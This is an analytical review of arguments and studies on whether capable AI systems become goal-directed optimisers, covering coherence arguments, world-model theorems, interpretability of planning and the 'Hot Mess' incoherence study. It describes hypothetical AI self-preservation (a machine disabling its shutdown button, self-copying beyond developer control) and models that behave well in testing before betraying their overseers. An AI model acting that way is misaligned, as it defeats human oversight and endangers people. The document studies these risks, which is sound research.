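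Defenders of the post answered that such a system still wants things, and that whether people can control what it wants is a separate question. This is a fair defence of Soares's title, but the warning about shutdown depends on the answer to that question. Byrnes's review lists some ways the warning might not come true. He repeats his proposal that an AI can care about things besides results. Designers might also shape its desire for results so that turning against people never looks attractive, even in new situations. People could also refuse to build systems that pursue long-term goals without a human in the loop.

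### What training and competition select

Ngo asked why training should produce a general optimiser when other kinds of system might score just as well. Yudkowsky replied that some problems require solving many subproblems, that one coherent set of patterns can often handle all of them, and that training is likely to find such a set before it finds a separate solution for each. As an example, he said that a system trained to drive red cars well would also be able to drive blue ones, because the two skills have so much in common. He thinks that designing a vaccine and taking over the world also have more in common than people realise.

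Ngo thought humans seek power for reasons that needn't apply to AI. Humans evolved in bodies that had to survive all day in a harsh environment, their societies rewarded power, and their genes pass on so little knowledge that everyone has to learn almost everything afresh. In his view, training on mathematics or science rewards power-seeking much less. He imagined an AI that is brilliant at experiments lasting hours or days but forgets what it is doing after a month, because nothing in its training rewarded a long memory. Yudkowsky answered that abilities can extend well beyond the training conditions. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL trained with a window of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then worked with about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by that tenfold increase. But the same increase would turn three days into a month, so his example depends on how far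 such abilities extend, which neither of them had a way to calculate.

Competition can favour weaker optimisers as well as stronger ones. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Jaan Tallinn, commenting on the exchange, said of bureaucracies that people like others to follow rules because it makes them easier to trust, and accept some loss of competence in return. If strong optimisers cause damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to buy weaker ones. Grace adds that the market would probably still settle on more goal-directedness than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on people other than the buyer and seller.

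Selection also doesn't guarantee that a system wants what its developers selected for. Early humans looked as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. When humans later invented birth control, it became clear that they had wanted other things, such as good meals and admiring friends, that used to go along with having descendants. Soares expects AI systems to end up with a similarly complicated mix of goals.

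The premises about obstacles and new routes support only competence, because a courier has to get round a closed road whatever the destination. The premise about wanting does support a target, but that target may last only as long as the task and need not be defined over states of the world. For example, a builder who wants to finish a bridge without bribing anyone can be just as persistent as one who cares only about the bridge. If an official refuses her a permit, she will look for another lawful route.

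Only the selection premise can specifically favour targets defined over states. This happens when developers or customers score the result but can't see how the system achieved it, as with the widget machine that disables its shutdown button.

### Dangerous answers without an agent

A system might also be dangerous without wanting anything. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) illustrates this with a story. Someone has built a text predictor with better intuition than any human, but with no wants, no memory and only about ten seconds of human-equivalent thought at a time. He asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests two online shops. When he asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

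The program is a crude agent. The model wrote it because it identified the program as a good answer to the question, not because it wanted to become an agent. The user doesn't run the program, but Veedrac then imagines what could happen if he did. It might crash or place a lot of unwanted orders. Or one copy of the model might detect that the copies are badly coordinated and write a better program to coordinate them. Further improvements could make the whole collection powerful enough to kill everyone.

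Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from "optimality", meaning how good the answers are, and that an agent is just an effective tool that good answers will tend to use. Veedrac distinguishes this from Yudkowsky's view, which puts more weight on search. Yudkowsky told Ngo that a strong enough search is itself dangerous, whatever the details of the planning. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and any effective search for ways to get more paperclips can find it. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* likewise traces the problem to the difficulty of searching for powerful plans that don't kill everyone. This difficulty arises for an oracle that only writes plans as well as for an AI that carries them out.

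Ngo tested this view by imagining a planner that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan, but only for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that such a planner makes sense and would be noticeably less dangerous, but still dangerous. If someone described the actual world to it as a hypothetical, it would produce dangerous plans without any internal change.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks a system is safe because it lacks desires, but a less convincing reason to expect catastrophe. A very strong search for chess moves is harmless because no move on the board can hurt anyone, so the danger depends on what the plans can contain as well as on how good they are. Veedrac also admits that nothing in the model's training selected for answers so much better than its training text, which leaves it unclear why the model gives them. Somebody also has to run the program. Veedrac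 grants that leaving it alone would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the user to run it, so a lack of desires does provide some protection.

### Money pumps

A separate argument, the *coherence argument*, starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose a collector owns a print of a harbour and has $100. She prefers a print of a mountain to the harbour, a print of a forest to the mountain, and the harbour to the forest, and she will pay $1 each time to swap her print for one she prefers. A dealer who stocks all three offers her one swap after another.

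| Trade | Print she holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Harbour | $100 |
| Harbour for mountain | Mountain | $99 |
| Mountain for forest | Forest | $98 |
| Forest for harbour | Harbour | $97 |

She has paid $3 to get back the print she started with. After 33 rounds, she has the harbour print and $1. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. It works only on someone whose preferences run in a circle. If she ranked the forest first, the mountain second and the harbour third, she would pay for two swaps and refuse the third.

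Proponents argue that other violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions also expose an agent to avoidable losses. A capable system would detect these losses and correct the behaviour that caused them, or lose out to systems that did. They conclude that the systems that remain will behave like expected-utility maximisers.

The philosopher Adam Bales rejects this inference in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), arguing that a system can avoid exploitation without acting as if it maximised expected utility. The collector shows one way to do it. Suppose she knows which three swaps the dealer will offer, and that he will leave as soon as she refuses one. She reasons backwards. If she ever held the forest, she would pay to swap it for the harbour. Accepting the forest therefore means ending up with the harbour, and she prefers the mountain, so she will refuse the forest. Accepting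 the first swap then means ending up with the mountain, which is worth $1 to her. She makes one trade and stops with the mountain and $99. Her preferences still run in a circle, but the dealer has not pumped her. (Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps that catch people who plan ahead like this, so looking ahead is not a complete defence.)

Elliott Thornley's objection concerns the condition that an agent can compare any two options. He argues that the theorems cited for the coherence argument either assume this condition or don't mention exploitation at all. An agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself from exploitation by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. The best reply to Thornley is that this rule also narrows the agent's choices over time, so after many trades it may act much as if it had ranked everything from the start. But that depends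 on which choices the agent meets, and it is a weaker conclusion than the original claim that the agent must either maximise expected utility or lose money.

The argument also depends on what the collector cares about. If she enjoys swapping prints, she has bought three pleasant exchanges for $3, and nobody has exploited her. Her trades are a loss only if she cares about which print and how much money she ends up with. So the money pump can't show that a capable system has a target over states, because we have to assume such a target to count anything as a loss.

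Grace accepts that coherence arguments imply some pressure towards maximising a utility function, but doubts that this pressure reliably turns a system into a utility maximiser. She imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, but values bananas, oranges and pears equally. She thinks such failed repairs are probably rarer than successful ones, but she doesn't know.

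She also thinks a system can be goal-directed to a degree. A thermostat does a little to keep a room at 68 degrees. A cleverer one might also open and close the windows, and an extreme one would buy research, influence the culture and build a mining empire to control the room's temperature. As an example of weak goal-directedness, Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but nothing in it would push it to become more coherent.

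Replying to this kind of objection from Ngo, Yudkowsky had agreed that humans contain only fragments of what he calls consequentialism, the choice of actions for their results. But he argued that human actions work only to the extent that those fragments approximate the real thing, just as an engine must obey the laws of thermodynamics even if it looks nothing like a textbook's ideal engine. This is a good reply for systems that get results in new circumstances, but it doesn't apply to Grace's robot, which she agrees would not find strange new ways to tidy a house. They therefore disagree about how much valuable work requires finding new methods. Grace considers this an empirical question. Nobody has measured how strong the pressures towards goal-directedness are, or how much goal-directedness a disaster would require.

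### Does success require a model and a search?

The *agent structure problem* is the question of whether a system that reliably reaches targets in many environments must contain certain parts, such as a model of the world and a search over plans. The answer affects what we should expect in unfamiliar situations, because a system that searches can look for a route nobody has used before, while one that relies on stored responses can't respond usefully to a situation those responses don't cover.

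Strictly speaking, a machine can be capable without planning, because a large enough table can imitate any planner. If somebody wrote the courier's 95 trillion rules, a machine that looked them up would deliver parcels just as reliably as a courier who thinks. Yudkowsky similarly conceded that when a cat catches a mouse, its brain may be looking up patterns without any obvious search. The patterns all point towards catching the mouse because evolution and the cat's earlier failures adjusted them.

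In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result about world models that uses a weak sense of "contain". An agent contains a world model in this sense if an observer can work out how the environment behaves from the agent's choices alone.

A simplified example shows how the proof works. A robot stands at a door that sticks, and each push opens it with a probability of 0.7. An observer offers the robot two goals for its next ten pushes, "the door opens more than *k* times" and "the door opens at most *k* times". The robot commits to one of them with its first action. Its choice doesn't affect the pushes, so it can only pick the likelier goal. If *k* is 6, it should choose "more than 6", which has a probability of 0.65. If *k* is 7, it should choose "at most 7", which has a probability of 0.62. By trying every value of *k*, the observer finds that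 the robot switches at 7 and infers that a push works about 7 times in 10. More pushes give a finer estimate, and the same procedure works for any action in any state.

The theorem makes several assumptions about the environment. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent can observe all of it, and the probabilities never change. The agent can also get from any state to any other, so that it can come back and try again. The agent's policy takes a goal as an input and involves no randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and *n* is its depth. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If an action really leads to some next state with probability *P*, the error in the observer's estimate of *P* is then limited:

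error ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The following figures are for a probability of one half.

| Depth of goals | Success compared with the best possible agent | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 101 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 1% | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 100% | 0.01 |

An agent with some success at very long tasks must therefore encode a good model, even if it usually fails. That model can still be inaccurate for rare events. With perfect success at depth 51, the estimate of a 1 in 10,000 probability can be off by 0.002, twenty times the probability itself.

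Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the next step needs no such model. For example, if it chooses one lever over another to turn on a light, its choice shows only that the first lever is at least as likely to work as the second. Both might work almost always or almost never. The theorem is therefore consistent with Soares's view that long tasks are special, although the difference it identifies is in what the agent knows.

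An experiment tested a version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents did not meet the theorem's assumptions, because they completely failed some goals at every depth tested. The procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on near-perfect agents, though the environment was tiny.

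Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, extend the result to agents that see only part of their environment, provided the agents are optimal and the observer can reset the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also covers partial observation and shows that goals combining just two sub-goals are enough. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had already shown that an agent that copes with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what.

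These results are stronger than the two kinds of theorem people used to cite. Richens and colleagues point out that the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller doesn't act at random. A controller that does the same thing in every state would satisfy that, so the theorem doesn't show, as it is supposed to, that every good controller is a model of what it controls. Theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's fit utilities, and sometimes beliefs, to an agent's choices, but they don't show that the agent has learned anything true about its surroundings.

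The world-model theorem doesn't show what goals a system has. The observer supplies the goals, and the agent pursues each one it is given. The proof requires a wide range of goals. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a policy for one fixed goal that looks only at the current state is one of 5²⁰ possible tables. It can hold at most about 46 bits of information, far too little to specify all the environment's probabilities with any precision. So the theorem applies to systems that people can point at many different targets, not to a system that only ever pursues one. The goals can also include particular actions and require sub-goals in a fixed order, which makes them goals about histories. The theorem therefore supports the model's claim about competence, but gives no special support to the idea that a system's target is defined over states.

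The theorem also does not show that the agent searches. According to Richens and colleagues, it establishes that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A giant table with an entry for every history and every goal would pass the observer's test as well as any planner. No real system could store such a table for long tasks, so real systems must produce their choices from something much smaller. They could do this by searching through a model, but Richens and colleagues note that people also handle new tasks by using rules of thumb and by comparing them with familiar ones.

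## How present AI systems produce their results

We can look for evidence of search in the behaviour of existing AI systems and inside their networks. We first have to distinguish several ways of getting a good outcome, because these systems combine them.

### Trying options, acting once and answering from memory

In 2019 the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimisation" covers two different activities. In *selection*, a process tries candidates, evaluates each one and keeps the best. An engineer might have a computer simulate a million wing shapes and then build the best one. Testing a bad shape uses only computing time and doesn't change the quality of the next. In *control*, there is only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile takes a single path through the air, each turn affects which turns are still possible, and the path can't be fully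 evaluated until it is too late to change it.

Optimisation power is easier to measure for selection than for control, because in selection the candidates are given and we can compare the winner with a random one. A guided missile, which is an example of control, takes only one path, so we have to choose a default distribution that determines which other paths to count.

Demski doesn't claim that the boundary between selection and control is sharp. A gambler with a row of slot machines can pull any lever at any time, which resembles selection, but she wins or loses money on every pull, so he classes her problem as control. One can also take place inside the other. A chess program has to win the game it is playing, which is control, and it chooses its moves by comparing huge numbers of continuations in its model of the board, which is selection.

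Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, distinguishes direct from amortised optimisation in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). *Direct* optimisation works out an answer to the problem at hand, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. *Amortised* optimisation uses many solved problems to learn a function that goes straight from a new problem to an answer. Its answers are stored responses in the sense that most of the computation happens during training and each use requires little. AlphaGo combines the two, since its network proposes moves and its tree search then examines where they lead. Extra time improves the search but not the network's initial proposals, which depend on how well training prepared it for such a position.

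Language models also combine selection with fixed calculation. Training them by gradient descent is selection, because it tries one version of the network after another and only the last has to work well. The trained network then produces each token by a fixed calculation, with no built-in step that compares alternatives. But a *reasoning model*, which developers train to write out its working before it answers, can propose an approach, find a mistake and try another. This is a search carried out in text through a series of those fixed calculations. Tools extend the search. A coding agent can select among five repairs by trying each in a copy of a program and keeping the one that works, but it can't select this way among actions it can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

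*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser more strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A *learned optimiser*, or mesa-optimiser, is a trained system that meets this definition. Its objective may differ from the one its developers used in training.

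A system can't qualify under this definition by its behaviour alone, however well it maximises something. Demski thinks the definition leaves out too much. A plant, for example, achieves complicated results in a changing environment, with no apparent search and no stored description of its target. He suggests that a powerful system of this kind might be severely misaligned, but that it would have no explicit plan to behave well only until it could get away with a betrayal. Evidence of internal search therefore matters more for some dangers, such as planned betrayal, than for others.

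### One predictor, many characters

The pseudonymous writer janus offered a different picture of language models in *Simulators* (2022). A network that learns to continue text has to continue the words of physicists, pirates and liars. janus compares the network to the laws of physics, and the characters it produces to objects that obey those laws. A character may have goals that the network as a whole doesn't share. If the text so far records a chess game between two beginners, the best prediction is a beginner's move, even if the network could also predict a master's.

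In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds use the game of twenty questions to illustrate how a language model can seem, in a single conversation, to have a fixed idea in mind when it has none. A person who says she has thought of an object will normally stick to it, but a language model may not have settled on one. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then has the model regenerate its reply, it may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

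On this view, a target belongs to a character, and its stability depends on how reliably the training and the prompt produce that character. Companies train their assistants further to make one character appear almost every time. Narrower training may not have this effect. Earlier work reported that a model took on Adolf Hitler's persona after training on innocuous facts that together match his biography. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same dataset and found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. The model seems to have learned to bring up Hitler in any context, rather than to have taken on a character with aims of its own.

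### Looking for plans inside networks

A large enough store of responses can imitate any planner, so researchers have started to look for plans inside neural networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung, Usman Anwar and colleagues did this with a network that plays Sokoban and has no built-in planning procedure. The player in Sokoban pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

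The researchers used *probes*, simple classifiers for reading a given fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, they tried to read the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The network's activity contained this information before the moves happened. Its plans developed over successive internal steps, much as in a search running forwards from the boxes and backwards from their destinations. The researchers could steer the player onto a different route by altering the activity to represent that route. The network also benefited from extra time to compute, as we would expect of direct optimisation under Millidge's distinction.

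*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues, reports planning on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made of *features* that each respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features affect one another. In one test, the model had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it started the line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit", and when they inserted a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

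*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, suggests that language models have only a limited ability to plan ahead. In the Qwen3 family of open models, an internal feature representing a word the model has yet to write, such as "accountant", can cause it to write "an" instead of "a". This ability grew with model size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets.

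The Sokoban network comes close to a learned optimiser. In the couplets, the model chooses a target word and writes the line to fit it, but that goal lasts for only one line. These experiments support the claim that the systems search when doing particular tasks, but they don't show an objective that persists from one task to the next.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

If a system pursues a persistent wrong objective, its failures should resemble one another. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) bases a measurement on this idea. Its title comes from a 2023 blog post by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who asked one group of people to rank 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another to rank them by coherence. The more intelligent something seemed to the first group, the less coherent it seemed to the second.

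The new study gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. *Bias* is how far the average result is from the intended one. *Variance* is how widely the results scatter around their average.

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

For example, a coding agent's program scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. It passes in eight runs out of ten, so the average score is 0.8. That is 0.2 short of a perfect score, so the squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04. Eight runs are 0.2 from the average and two are 0.8 away, which gives a variance of 0.16. The error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance, or 0.20, and the incoherence is 0.16 ÷ 0.20, or 0.8. If the program had failed every time, the error would have been 1, all of it bias, and the incoherence would have been 0.

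For a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence always equals the pass rate, because the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and the error is 1 − *p*. With several tests, the study adds up the variances and divides by the sum of the errors, so a better agent can easily be more incoherent:

| | Test A | Test B | Total error | Total variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | passes 8 of 10 | passes 0 of 10 | 1.20 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
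| Stronger agent | passes 10 of 10 | passes 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models. The tests included two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA on graduate-level science and MMLU on general knowledge, for which the study mainly used a version of the split based on logarithms. They also included SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software and unit tests check the result, and safety questions, for example about self-preservation.

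The clearest finding is that incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer or took more actions to answer. This held on all the benchmarks, although for the safety questions the paper leaves out sets that showed no noticeable trend. In one example, which the researchers picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

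Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so the study also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at their median length. The longer answers were considerably more incoherent but about equally accurate. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

Averaging several answers also helped. With o4-mini, doubling the number of answers averaged halved the variance but did not change the bias. An agent can't use this method for actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

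The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their incoherence fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. On the hardest MMLU questions, incoherence also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models but not in Meta's Llama 3 models.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. They still worry about systems that consistently pursue a badly chosen goal because their developers trained them to.

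### Transformers that imitate steepest descent

Hägele and colleagues studied whether a network becomes an optimiser before or after it acquires the right objective, which benchmarks don't show. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate an optimiser with a known objective. The objective was to minimise a smooth function of four variables that had one lowest point and curved fifty times more sharply in some directions than in others. At each step, the optimiser moved a fixed distance in the direction of steepest descent. It made 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each from random starting points. The transformers learned to predict each step from the current position. Both were written as strings of digits, so the task was next-token prediction, as in a language model.

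Each transformer then generated its own paths of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. The researchers measured bias and variance from where these paths ended. The models ranged from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. The larger models also followed the true path for longer. Hägele and colleagues infer that networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

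The transformers always chose their most probable token, so repeating a journey from the same start would give the same result. The variance here must therefore come from the different starting points, unlike the variance in the benchmarks. This makes the experiment a good test of an optimising system in Flint's sense, because it shows how reliably a system reaches the same place from many starting points.

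But it weakens the inference about objectives. If the starting points surround the lowest point evenly, even a network that never moved would have no bias, because its end points would average to the target. The training data also contained only the correct objective, so the experiment can't measure how often training on more ambiguous data would produce a competent optimiser with the wrong objective.

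The study connects this experiment to a general claim that language models are *dynamical systems* and have to be trained to act as optimisers. In a dynamical system, such as the weather, the present state determines what can come next. Each token that a model produces changes the text from which it produces the next, so its output traces a path through the space of possible texts. Very few dynamical systems move steadily towards a fixed target. Those that do have "measure zero", meaning that a system drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being one. Hägele and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect AI to act as an optimiser without considerable effort, or expect this to be easier than instilling other properties.

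### How much the ratio can show

RobertM, a member of the LessWrong forum, disputes these conclusions in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its incoherence is almost 1, but its errors are so small that it might be a superb optimiser. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be a much better position, because such a model would not pursue the same wrong goal every time it departed from its intended one. He made an exception for models that developers had directly trained towards a bad goal.

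His reply is reasonable as a claim about mistakes, but it gives no reason to think that the model optimises weakly. The exception is also large. If developers specify a goal badly and measure success by that same specification, a model that pursues it perfectly will show no error. According to the paper, where goals are badly specified, the bad specification should account for most of the error in very capable models, because other kinds of error shrink as models improve.

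RobertM thinks the argument from the rarity of optimisers is empty. He quotes a response from Claude Opus 4.5 that systems able to produce grammatical English or do arithmetic are just as rare among all dynamical systems, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, since almost every interesting property takes hard work to instil. RobertM argues that AI companies are doing that work because they want systems that can solve very hard problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the companies are trying to reduce total error and put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. He may be right, but both sides now accept that training can produce rare kinds of system, so the rarity of optimisers is weak evidence of how strongly a trained system will optimise.

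They also disagreed about a system that behaves well during testing but later pursues a different goal. Sohl-Dickstein said that its failures would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is correct once the system acts on that goal, but during the test it would mostly give the intended answers, and its remaining mistakes could well be random. A commenter added that variance isn't always a fault, since the best strategy in many games is to randomise. One of the researchers conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing name for what they measured and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

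The most damaging criticism of the results on model size comes from Graham and colleagues, who ran made-up sets of answers through the study's code. Each row below shows nine answers to a question with three options. The correct answer is A.

| How the nine answers fall | Incoherence |
|---|---|
| A eight times, B once | 1.000 |
| A four times, B three times, C twice | 0.997 |
| Each option three times | 0.940 |
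| A once, B eight times | 0.125 |

For multiple-choice questions, the ratio is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. A higher ratio is worse, and a model that is right eight times out of nine gets the worst possible score, higher than a model whose answers are spread evenly. Questions that a model always gets wrong increase only the number of wrong answers. A larger model has fewer of these questions, so its ratio can rise even if it changes its answers less often.

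Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On GPQA and the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. By these measures, larger models are more consistent, and the original paper's evidence that size can increase incoherence on hard questions mostly reflects how it defined the ratio.

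The finding on reasoning length is more robust. The ratio rises on questions that models reason about for longer, even though models are less accurate on those questions, which should tend to lower it. The cause is less certain. Being unsure may lead a model both to reason for longer and to vary its answer. One critic suggested that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can, which would be a property of the questions and would affect any model. Larger reasoning budgets bring a small benefit, which also suggests that length itself is not the cause.

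### Newer models

*The Hot Mess of AI* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, but the research dates from the summer of 2025, and the commercial models it tested are now several generations old. Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They wrote 175 questions on which a model would have little reason to vary its answer. One asks whether it's fine to drive home after four beers, and another asks what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself beyond its developers' control.

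Each model answered each question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 put answers in separate groups if no single agent could sincerely hold them together. The researchers expressed the spread as an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all 20 answers are compatible, about 1.2 if one contradicts the other 19, and 2 if the answers split evenly between two positions. The 16 models averaged 1.06, and each took a single position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on insecure code, a method often used to make stand-ins for a misaligned AI, scored about 2.4.

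This is good evidence that current models hold steady positions on clear questions. It doesn't test Hägele and colleagues' finding that scatter is greatest in long chains of reasoning and action. The questions call for short answers, and the newer models ran with reasoning switched off, while three older ones ran with it kept low.

Two other studies looked at longer reasoning in newer models. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values distort their estimates. For Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning was associated with less distortion on eight of nine estimation questions, though the study cautions against concluding that the extra reasoning caused this. In *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of hard logic problems in Chinese, Claude Opus 5 typically used 73,400 tokens when it answered the hardest problems correctly and 9,500 when it got them wrong. So longer reasoning is not generally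 associated with worse answers in these models. Neither result separates consistent errors from scattered ones, as a direct update of the hot mess study would have to.

### Preferences and effort

A model can take the same position every time without having anything like a utility function. *Utility Engineering* (2025) looked for one by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, thousands of times over. It assumed that each option has an average utility, μ, and some random variation around it with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing A over B is then

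P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. If the averages are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose A about 76 per cent of the time. One set of utilities has to account for all the pairs at once, so the model can fail. It fitted more capable models better, and *Utility Engineering* concludes that they develop increasingly coherent values.

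Several later results, which Graham and colleagues summarise, count against the stronger readings of this. If a question has no neutral option, a model with no preference must still name one of the options, and weak associations with the words may decide which. When Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) took the option a model had already chosen, added more of whatever made it attractive, and found that models at every level of capability often failed to choose the improved version. Trhlik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs contain multitudes*, found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing. *When preferences fail to become incentives* (2026), by Zhou and Ackerman, found that stated preferences don't predict how models behave on real tasks.

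The last finding matters most for the optimisation model. An optimisation process both ranks outcomes and acts to bring about those at the top. *Utility Engineering* provides evidence of a ranking, at least for forced choices. Separate evidence would be needed to show that the ranking governs what a model does when nobody has asked it to choose.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring the pursuit of a goal. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities towards a goal it has been given. Suppose a model has to find the heaviest of several parcels with an unreliable scale. In a separate exercise, it weighs one parcel repeatedly and averages the readings correctly. If it then weighs each parcel only once and picks the wrong one, it didn't use a skill it had. Everitt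 and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks they designed and found that most of the models were not fully goal-directed.

This separates competence from effort better than a benchmark score can. The result is still ambiguous, because failing to notice that a skill applies may itself be a lack of competence. The researchers also chose the goals, so a perfect score would show that the model was devoted to an assigned goal, but not what it would pursue otherwise. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that as systems become more capable, success becomes a weaker sign that their objectives are the intended ones, because good behaviour is also useful to a system with other objectives.

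### Longer tasks

If long tasks require getting round obstacles, the best evidence that present systems are becoming able to do this comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

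*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reported a correction that lowered METR's time horizons for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A horizon refers to the time people take to do a task, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work unsupervised for two hours.

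Time horizons measure a model's competence at completing tasks. A model that completes a five-hour task has reached a target somebody gave it, probably despite some unexpected difficulties, but it might drop that target as soon as the task ends. Horizons also don't show how failures are distributed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) criticises METR's horizon study for not analysing variation between repeated runs. A 50 per cent success rate could mean that a model always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest, or that it completes each task half the time.

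On an older benchmark of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o completed 61 per cent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only 25 per cent when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. If every attempt had a 61 per cent chance of success, it would have completed about 2 per cent of the tasks all eight times (0.61⁸). If it always succeeded on the same tasks, the figure would have stayed at 61 per cent. The actual result is in between, so GPT-4o was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

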